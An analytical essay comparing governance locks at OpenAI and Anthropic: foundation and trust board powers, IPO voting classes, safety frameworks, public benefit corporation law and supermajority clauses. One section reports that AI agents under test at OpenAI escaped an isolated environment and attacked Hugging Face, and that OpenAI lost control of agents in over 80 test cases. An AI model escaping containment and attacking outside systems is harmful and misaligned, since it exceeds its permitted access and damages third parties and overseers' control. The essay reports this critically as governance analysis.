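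The second director who serves only the Foundation is Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. OpenAI appointed him about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum and a public relations move after a bad summer. But OpenAI kept its agreement and chose someone with more relevant expertise than it required. Still, Christiano and Kolter would lose an ordinary vote if the other nine directors opposed them.

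Several directors have other interests in OpenAI's business. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers to appear on OpenAI's website. None of this proves that anyone put private gain ahead of the mission. But the 2019 rules barred directors with a stake in the partnership from voting on conflicts with the mission, while the 2025 agreement lets the company's board decide which of its members count as independent.

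#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed one of OpenAI's own servers. The company repaired it and restarted the tests three days later.

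Not For Private Gain rates the condition on safety decisions as "potentially noncompliant" because of the attack. The question seems fair, but a finding of noncompliance would be premature. Staff can misjudge a danger without weighing it against profit, and the condition applies to directors, who may not have known about the warnings. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the safety committee heard about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. Such a committee depends on the company to tell it when something has gone wrong.

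On November 16, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

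Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although he had negotiated a specific safety agreement a year earlier. These laws provide remedies that the agreement lacks, including civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a negligible sum for a company seeking a valuation above $1 trillion. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter more.

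OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have reported their own models breaking into outside systems, which supports the claim that the technical problem is widespread. But this is not evidence against the accusation that OpenAI falsely told the public its tests were under control.

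#### Safety rules that OpenAI writes itself

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote and can revise, sets out when it considers a model too dangerous to develop or release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Breaking the second framework can bring penalties under SB 53, but OpenAI promises less in it. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities and to work with outside evaluators. Not For Private Gain found no commitment to stop in the newer framework. On outside involvement, that framework provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

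A company has an obvious reason to promise less when it can be punished for breaking its word. Promising less may also be prudent, because a detailed legal promise could prevent OpenAI from adopting a better safeguard later. But as a result, nobody can enforce the strongest commitments. In August, OpenAI slowed some training and said it would update the Preparedness Framework after finding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The framework was supposed to contain safeguards for such a model before one existed.

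#### What became of the promise to help a rival

In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, Altman (2026) commits the company to spreading access to AI widely. If serious safety problems remain unsolved, he foresees working with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He does not repeat the charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival. He emphasizes that OpenAI is "prepared to update our positions as we learn more", and promises to be open about when and why the principles change.

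OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to step aside for a safer competitor, although Euronews (2026) concluded that it would no longer do so. OpenAI never announced such a change, and the 2018 charter was still on its website in September with the clause intact. The California agreement requires the company to publish the charter, and Delaware's conditions require it to use the charter's principles. But the 21-day notice rule covers the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation and does not mention the charter's clause about rivals. OpenAI has also given little sign of how it would carry out the promise. Altman expects to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so a company that still meant to help a rival in the last two years before AGI would already need a way to decide which rivals qualify.

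OpenAI's descriptions of its mission have changed more than the legal text. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the latest version dropped "safely". The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission, which overstates the legal effect. The change is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to present itself than of what its directors are allowed to do, because the agreements preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and added separate duties on safety.

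### The planned share listing

On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" because OpenAI would need so much capital, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. By June 2026 the company had filed confidentially to list, and within days 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing concerns about AI safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

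OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than expected. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but the weak demand makes the delay poor evidence that OpenAI would give up money for its mission.

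A stock market listing could make some promises easier to check. OpenAI would have to explain the Class N stock to buyers and could face lawsuits if it misled them about who controls the company. Shareholders who bought after that disclosure would also have little ground to complain when the Foundation used its power. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

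But a listing would also make using that power riskier. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 put at risk a company worth about $86 billion, and gave way within days. At the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, a similar decision would put more than 14 times as much at risk, and the share price could fall publicly while the directors were still deciding.

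## Power to appoint the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, but people who buy them get almost no say in who runs the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a mission body, elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's founders have enough votes to choose the other three.

At most companies, including public benefit corporations, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors a reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that it had therefore created "a different kind of stockholder". The trustees were to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that executives had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, not just to release them first.

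The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove directors. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar power through its Class N stock. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but those shares carry no votes.)

### A staged handover of board seats

Anthropic planned to give the trustees a majority of the board in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the original schedule, which they helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case.

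Anthropic waited because a young company often works best with few people in charge, which is much the same reason Walden gives in his playbook for blockchain founders. But Anthropic's schedule was stricter than the playbook. The company named the people who would receive the power and set a deadline. It also put the trust's stock into its charter in 2023, when control of the company was worth far less than it is now.

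| Step | Schedule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First director elected by the trust | From 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 |
| Second director | After a set time or amount of fundraising | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| Right to elect a majority | Within four years, so by 2027 | Four of seven seats, February 2026 |
| Majority in office | No separate date | April 14, 2026 |

Anthropic thus met its deadline more than a year early, but the four years were only an outer limit. Under an earlier version of the charter, the last step could also follow a decision by the board that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The clause left the timing of that decision to the board, which the trust did not yet control. The online post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, whose author obtained the charter from the state of Delaware, cites a total of $13.7 billion raised by November 2024. If the directors had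 made the decision as soon as the money came in, the trust might have been entitled to its majority well before February 2026.

The trustees also took time to fill the board seats they controlled. Several months is a reasonable time to look for a good director, and an empty seat does not break Anthropic's promise. Still, directors elected by the trust held a majority for less than seven weeks in the spring of 2026. The majority began when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and it ended in May, when Kreps resigned.

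*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had not replaced Kreps by October 7. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. During those months, while the trust was one director short of the majority it had waited three years for, Anthropic prepared its largest governance change since 2023, a listing that included a new voting share for its founders.

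### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, and trading was due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows who can vote, based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on the final prospectus as reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
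|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors and the founders personally | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
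| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The founders alone can win the general vote, which covers nearly everything shareholders decide. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a general vote. Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

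The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce the 50.1%. Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

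Outside investors have lost some formal power. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its recent and future investors to fill. The general vote, in which the founders decide the outcome, has since replaced that seat.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has general voting rights. Their contracts may matter more than their shares. Rijo found that Google can make some of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. If directors held back an important model for several months, Anthropic would lose income it needs for those payments and might also lose some financing. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

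### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. The original rules required them to consult the directors and the chief executive first, and under the prospectus they must give a board committee advance notice. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many.

Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does the job badly, but a trustee who annoys the others can also be out within a year. A trustee who wants to oppose the company therefore needs the other trustees' continuing support, though not the approval of Anthropic's executives.

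Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the first five, has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 but was no longer one in late October. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. The fifth seat was vacant.

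Anthropic says the trustees' expertise covers AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four is known mainly for AI safety research, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis could be more useful in an emergency than technical knowledge. But trustees who cannot assess a model's dangers themselves must rely on others, and most people who know the model well work for Anthropic.

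The trustees have a broad right to request information and resources from Anthropic. The company may refuse some requests, such as those that would expose confidential customer information or whose burden would clearly far outweigh their benefit. It must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but the notice gives them time to act through the directors they appoint.

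The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. That makes them harder to buy off than the third person in Schelling's house sale, but it also means they lose no money if they stay silent when they should object. Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested but doesn't say the same of the directors they elect, who vote on the board.

### Changing or overriding the trust

Morley and colleagues set out the original rules for changing the trust. The trustees could change it with the agreement of the shareholders, or with the agreement of the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been seeking approval from directors they had mostly chosen. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which was the most important way out of the commitment.

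In 2023, the lawyers and Anthropic said that this supermajority would grow with the trust's power, but not how large it had to be. A clause in the charter, as quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required at least 85% of the general votes, excluding any held by the trust. Alternatively, separate groups of investors could approve, including holders of 50% of the earliest preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Preferred stock is the kind that investors in private companies usually hold.

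The post left open whether this clause was the override that Anthropic had described. The September 2026 version does not settle this. It allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed, so loops inferred that the override had to be in the separate trust agreement. The 85% figure also predates the listing, which introduced a new set of share classes, so it is not a reliable guide to the current threshold.

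Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. His summary does not give the percentage of employee votes required. Employees would presumably vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic planned as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

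#### How the founders' share changes the arithmetic

Suppose an override needs a fraction θ of the general vote. The founders' share supplies 0.501 of it, so they also need this fraction of the Class A votes:

f = (θ − 0.501) / 0.499

They would need a third of the Class A votes if the threshold were two thirds, half if it were 75%, and 70% if it were 85%. The founders' own Class A shares would provide some of those votes. These thresholds are illustrative. A separate employee vote would add another condition.

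Without the founders, the Class A holders could not reach any of these thresholds, because together they have only 49.9% of the general vote. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The founders' share makes this much less likely if the override counts general votes. That share protects the trust from impatient investors by giving more power to the founders, who run the company the trust is supposed to check.

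The employees would then decide whether the founders succeeded. Many own shares and would gain from a profitable release, though some joined Anthropic because of its mission. An employee who leaves for a rival loses the Class E stock, according to Rijo. Anyone who resigned in protest and joined a rival would therefore lose a vote that might have protected the trust.

#### Which documents are public

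For three years, outsiders could check little of this. They could get the charter from Delaware, but Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a voting agreement that loops thought might restrict how the trust chose directors. The post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for never showing publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

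Anthropic published much more when it filed for its listing on October 26, 2026. Rijo's inventory lists the charter and bylaws, the trust and founder agreements, a stockholders' agreement and the charity proxies. But Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's money, so readers can examine the trust's formal powers more easily than the financial pressure on the directors it elects.

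### Who would win a dispute

#### Over releasing a model

Anthropic's trustees cannot forbid its executives to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a release directly. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's executives must bring such a decision to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for this.

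The trustees would have to work through the directors. If all four of the trust's seats are full and those directors agree, they can outvote the other three and order the executives to wait. But directors owe their duties to the company and need not do what the trustees want. The trustees could replace directors who refused, but that would take time. Zinner, whose article credits a bot as co-author, reports that one of the four seats needs an additional approval, so the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

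Delay favors the executives, since they can release the model while the trustees are still gathering information and support. Anthropic could later withdraw a model that runs on its own systems, but it could not undo harm the model had already done. The executives would probably win a dispute that began a few days before the release. The trust would have a better chance if it learned of the danger months before the release and the directors it appointed stayed united.

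#### Over dismissing the chief executive

The board appoints the chief executive, so four directors could dismiss Amodei even if every founder objected. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the trust's directors would hold three of the six votes. The charter in force before the listing barred a chief executive with a conflict of interest from breaking a tie, and Amodei would plainly have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal. But a tied motion would still fail, so the trust's directors would need one more vote or for Amodei to abstain.

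Dismissing Amodei would not end his influence. The founders could use their votes for the other three seats to keep him on the board. His sister Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, is the company's president and chairs the board. He would also remain one of the best-known people in the field, and some employees might follow him elsewhere.

OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but if Mowshowitz is right, they may also be able to vote with the founders to overrule the trust. A new board could then reinstate Amodei. This legal route is more orderly than a mass resignation, but it may also make the trust's decision easier to reverse. A dismissal would probably last only if the trustees could persuade much of the staff that it was justified.

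#### Over changing the trust

The trustees are safest if outside investors want to abolish the trust but the founders want to keep it, because the investors cannot win a general vote. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares in one.

The trust is in more danger if it has just blocked something the founders want. Under Delaware law, the board ordinarily has to approve a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it, so four united directors could block an amendment that weakened the trust. The founders might be able to bypass the board through an override in the trust agreement, but they would need enough support from employees. The trustees would then have to argue their case to employees whose shares might be worth more if the trustees lost.

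The trustees would need the shareholders' consent under the 2023 rules to gain more power, such as a direct veto over releases. The founders now control the general vote, so the trust can become stronger only if they agree. However, it might become weaker without the trustees' agreement.

### Anthropic's reasons and the untested refusal

Anthropic defended the override in 2023 by calling the trust an experiment. It said people rarely get a structure like this right on the first try, and it wanted a way to correct mistakes without making the trust easy to undo. It raised the required majority over time because it expected to learn how well the trust worked and expected the stakes to grow. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects shareholders from the trustees.

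That protection has a reasonable purpose. Nobody outside the trust elects the trustees, who could misjudge a danger or use their power for some other cause. The public cannot replace them, and the lawyers' account lists only the company and certain large, long-term shareholders as able to enforce the trust's terms. Without an override, Anthropic might have to go to court to deal with a bad group of trustees.

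But the founders and employees would be most tempted to use an override when the trustees had refused something profitable, whether or not the refusal was a mistake. If an override took effect only after a long wait, such as a year, shareholders could still repair a bad design, but they could not use it to force through a release planned for next week.

Anthropic's case for founder control rests on a different danger, pressure from outside shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to shield the founders from this pressure. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would have given him little protection. Founders who care about safety could use their votes to support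 a costly delay that other shareholders opposed.

This makes the mission safer while the founders remain committed to it, but it does not bind them. If they came to believe that Anthropic had to release a dangerous model to stay ahead of a less careful rival, the same votes would protect that decision from outsiders. The founders' share lapses if enough of them leave, which would give the trust more influence, but there is no deadline for this as there was for the trust's board seats.

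Critics' main remaining objection is that the trust has never visibly refused anything at great cost to Anthropic. Its public decisions are appointments, mostly of experienced executives and public figures whom the founders might well have chosen themselves. This record is consistent with both a cooperative trust that is ready to object when necessary and a powerless one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Frazier calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

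The best test would be if the trust's directors delayed a release that the executives clearly wanted, at a substantial cost in revenue, and the executives complied. A delay the executives agreed with would prove much less. The trustees could also show their independence by electing a director whom the founders openly opposed, or by removing one whom the founders wanted to keep. If the founders then tried to override the trust and the employees voted them down, that would suggest the override is hard to use. These events would show that the trustees could act on their judgment, but not that they had judged the danger correctly.

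Outsiders may not hear about a test when it happens. As a listed company, Anthropic has to announce a director's departure promptly and, if the director resigned over a disagreement, generally has to describe it. It has no similar duty to announce that it has postponed a model the public did not know about, so a dispute over a director is more likely to become public than one over a release.

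## Locks in company law and who can enforce them

On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after its shares were due to start trading, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its newest model for six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Dario Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He explained the decision in an essay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

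Anthropic probably lost some revenue by waiting, but its own management chose to wait, so the delay is weak evidence of what a less cautious successor would do. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company then removed that commitment, which required no outsider's consent.

Company law offers stronger locks, or rules that make it harder for later leaders to drop a promise. Founders can write a mission into the company's charter, require a large majority to change it, appoint guardians to defend it, or give control to a foundation. Variant, a startup investor, warns that stronger locks also make it harder for a company to raise money, because investors pay partly for influence.

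### Promises the company can drop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of AI capability. If safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy described the next set of safeguards in detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

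The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet its own standard, the company developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the same month, it narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change in its list of revisions on the grounds that stolen models were not the main danger at that level. That may be correct, but Anthropic was making this judgment about its own obligations.

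The larger change came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

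The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Even then, it expected that it could not meet the highest standards alone, and it hoped governments would help by the time it needed the help. This is a fairly pure case of time inconsistency. The promise was useful when Anthropic made it, partly because it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies, but it became unattractive as the date for keeping it approached.

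People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The leader of the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitment broken. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also announced the change openly, before the old rule had forced it to pause, though anyone who had relied on the promise of a pause still lost it.

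Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match their precautions. Anthropic judges whether either condition applies, though according to the policy it will often lack the information to know. Other goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

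Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company revised it eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Not every revision weakened it. The April 2026 revision, for example, gave the trustees the power to approve the outside experts who review Anthropic's risk reports. But the trustees have only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy itself, so the board can make changes they oppose.

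*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions would make it difficult for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly. However, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and an internal safety group only makes recommendations.

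Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI began to rewrite this framework in August, it also paused training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave up something valuable although no one could force it to. Both companies also revised their rules at about the time they were becoming burdensome to follow.

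Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. That makes changes easier to see, but developers still write most of the content.

#### DeepMind's ethics board and xAI's label

Founders who sell their company can demand a promise from the buyer. Tallarita recalls in a 2024 article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket that DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced technology. Variant reports that the board met once before Google replaced it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind into its main AI group.

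DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they signed the sale to Google. Afterward Google owned all the shares and votes, and the founders' main remaining threat was to resign. They would have had more leverage if the sale had given the ethics board its own shares, or if Google had owed a large payment for dissolving the board.

A company can easily give up its legal status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Elon Musk's company xAI registered as a PBC in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, the same year Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. According to Variant, xAI never published the progress reports that the status required.

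### What public benefit law requires

The PBC exists because ordinary company law can keep directors from protecting a mission. The founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, adopted a defense against eBay, a minority shareholder that wanted to make more money from the site. In 2010 a Delaware court struck the defense down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not protect its culture at the shareholders' expense. Delaware created the PBC three years later.

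Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not rank the interests that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, so patients, for example, cannot sue a PBC for neglecting a mission to cure them.

Shareholders can sue, but courts judge directors by a lenient test. Suppose an AI company's directors read a safety assessment and a revenue forecast and then vote to release a risky model. A shareholder who thinks they gave safety too little weight would have to show that the directors were uninformed, that they had a conflict of interest, or that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Because the directors read both documents, it would be hard to show that they were uninformed. A director's ownership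 of shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. And if competitors would also have released the model, a judge is unlikely to find that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

Section 367 lets shareholders bring such a case only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, for a company listed on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, 2% would cost about $25 billion, so only a handful of investors could sue while it stays private. After a listing, a holder with $2 million of shares could sue. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a modest foundation could afford.

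Even a shareholder that can sue may not know what to sue about, because the public benefit corporation's reports to shareholders may contain little information. The charter or bylaws may require reports more often than every two years, or require them to be public or checked against an outside standard, but the law does not.

According to Variant's June 2026 review, no court has held a company to its public benefit mission in the roughly fifteen years since the first PBC law. Only four listed Delaware PBCs had faced shareholder suits, and none of the suits concerned the duty to balance. Variant blames the lenient test, vague missions and the limited remedy. One charter lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits, and a judge would struggle to find that the company had breached it. A shareholder who wins gets an order for the company to change course, but no money.

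The duty may have an effect despite the absence of rulings. Directors may follow their lawyers' advice to consider the mission, and a company that keeps its promise gives nobody a reason to sue. The law also protects directors who choose to sacrifice profit, which would have helped Craigslist's founders, but it does much less to constrain directors who don't want to. The law professors Fisch and Solomon conclude that unless PBCs adopt better defined and more enforceable purposes, those with traded shares will probably behave like other listed companies.

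PBC status also doesn't stop a business from moving to another company. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company that had promised to improve "human well-being and productivity". Inflection remained a PBC with the same mission, but it had few people left to pursue it.

### Supermajority clauses

The easiest improvement is a charter clause that requires more than a simple majority to change the mission or drop public benefit corporation (PBC) status. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann 2024) examines the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding one shell company. Only four required more than a simple majority to weaken the mission. Thirteen of the other 15 required it to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause.

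Lawyers' inexperience may explain some of this. Most law firms in the study had taken only one PBC public, and those with more experience tended to write stronger commitments. Dammann therefore advises lawmakers to wait and see which designs work. But investors may also have resisted the clause, and we can't tell from the charters alone what the negotiators asked for and gave up. The link with experience is also tentative because it rests on only 19 companies.

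Nine of the 19 had dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually the founders, extra votes. Like the founders' share at Anthropic, these shares protect the mission only while the founders still believe in it.

Without either protection, a mission that costs money attracts buyers who would end it. Dammann describes how this works. If a company's shares trade at $80 because of its mission but would be worth $100 without it, a buyer can offer $90, drop the mission and make a profit. Shareholders who support the mission would have to turn down a $10 premium on each share to keep it.

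#### How The Trade Desk moved to Nevada

A supermajority requirement protects a mission only against the changes it covers. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, was not a PBC, but its charter similarly required two thirds of the votes to amend or repeal it. In 2024 the company proposed to convert from a Delaware corporation into a Nevada one, which would replace the entire charter. A shareholder sued, arguing that the conversion also needed two thirds of the votes.

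The Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed that November. *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2024) explains the reasoning. Delaware law has one section on amending a charter and another on converting a company, and an action that is valid under one does not have to satisfy the other, even if the result is the same. The section on conversion requires a simple majority. The Trade Desk's clause mentioned amendment and repeal but did not say that it covered amendment or repeal through a conversion.

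The difference decided the outcome. According to Legal Dive, the judge noted that the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. He needed about 2% of the remaining votes for a simple majority, but would have needed about 35% of them for two thirds. In terms of the escape-route condition, the company had made one route harder but left a much easier one open.

Adding the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" to the clause would have closed this loophole. Delaware's courts have said for decades that drafters who want a clause to cover such changes should include that wording, and they treat its absence as deliberate. Weinstein and colleagues add that the judge ruled only on the number of votes. The shareholder could still argue that the move was unfair, so a technically valid escape may still fail in court.

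The same gap can affect a special class of shares. Delaware normally lets a class vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights. But in 1989 the Court of Chancery allowed a merger that might harm preferred shareholders to go ahead without their separate vote. In a 1998 case the state's supreme court sided with preferred shareholders because their charter did mention mergers. OpenAI's Class N and Anthropic's Class T shares need similar wording. Anthropic's founders alone can win a general vote, so only the board and the charter's wording could stop them from carrying out a conversion.

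Moves like this have been rare. Between January 2021 and August 2024, 18 Delaware corporations proposed to leave for another state and eight did. All eight apparently had a controlling shareholder. But a supermajority clause should stop a controlling shareholder who wants to escape a promise.

### Guardians who can be removed

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal set up an independent board to defend the brand's social mission and gave it authority over that mission. Variant describes this as a standing veto that held for 25 years. That somewhat overstates the board's power, since Unilever sold the brand's business in Israel to a local company in 2022 despite the board's objections. Still, the board survived far longer than DeepMind's, and it could publicly oppose a parent company many times the size of Ben & Jerry's.

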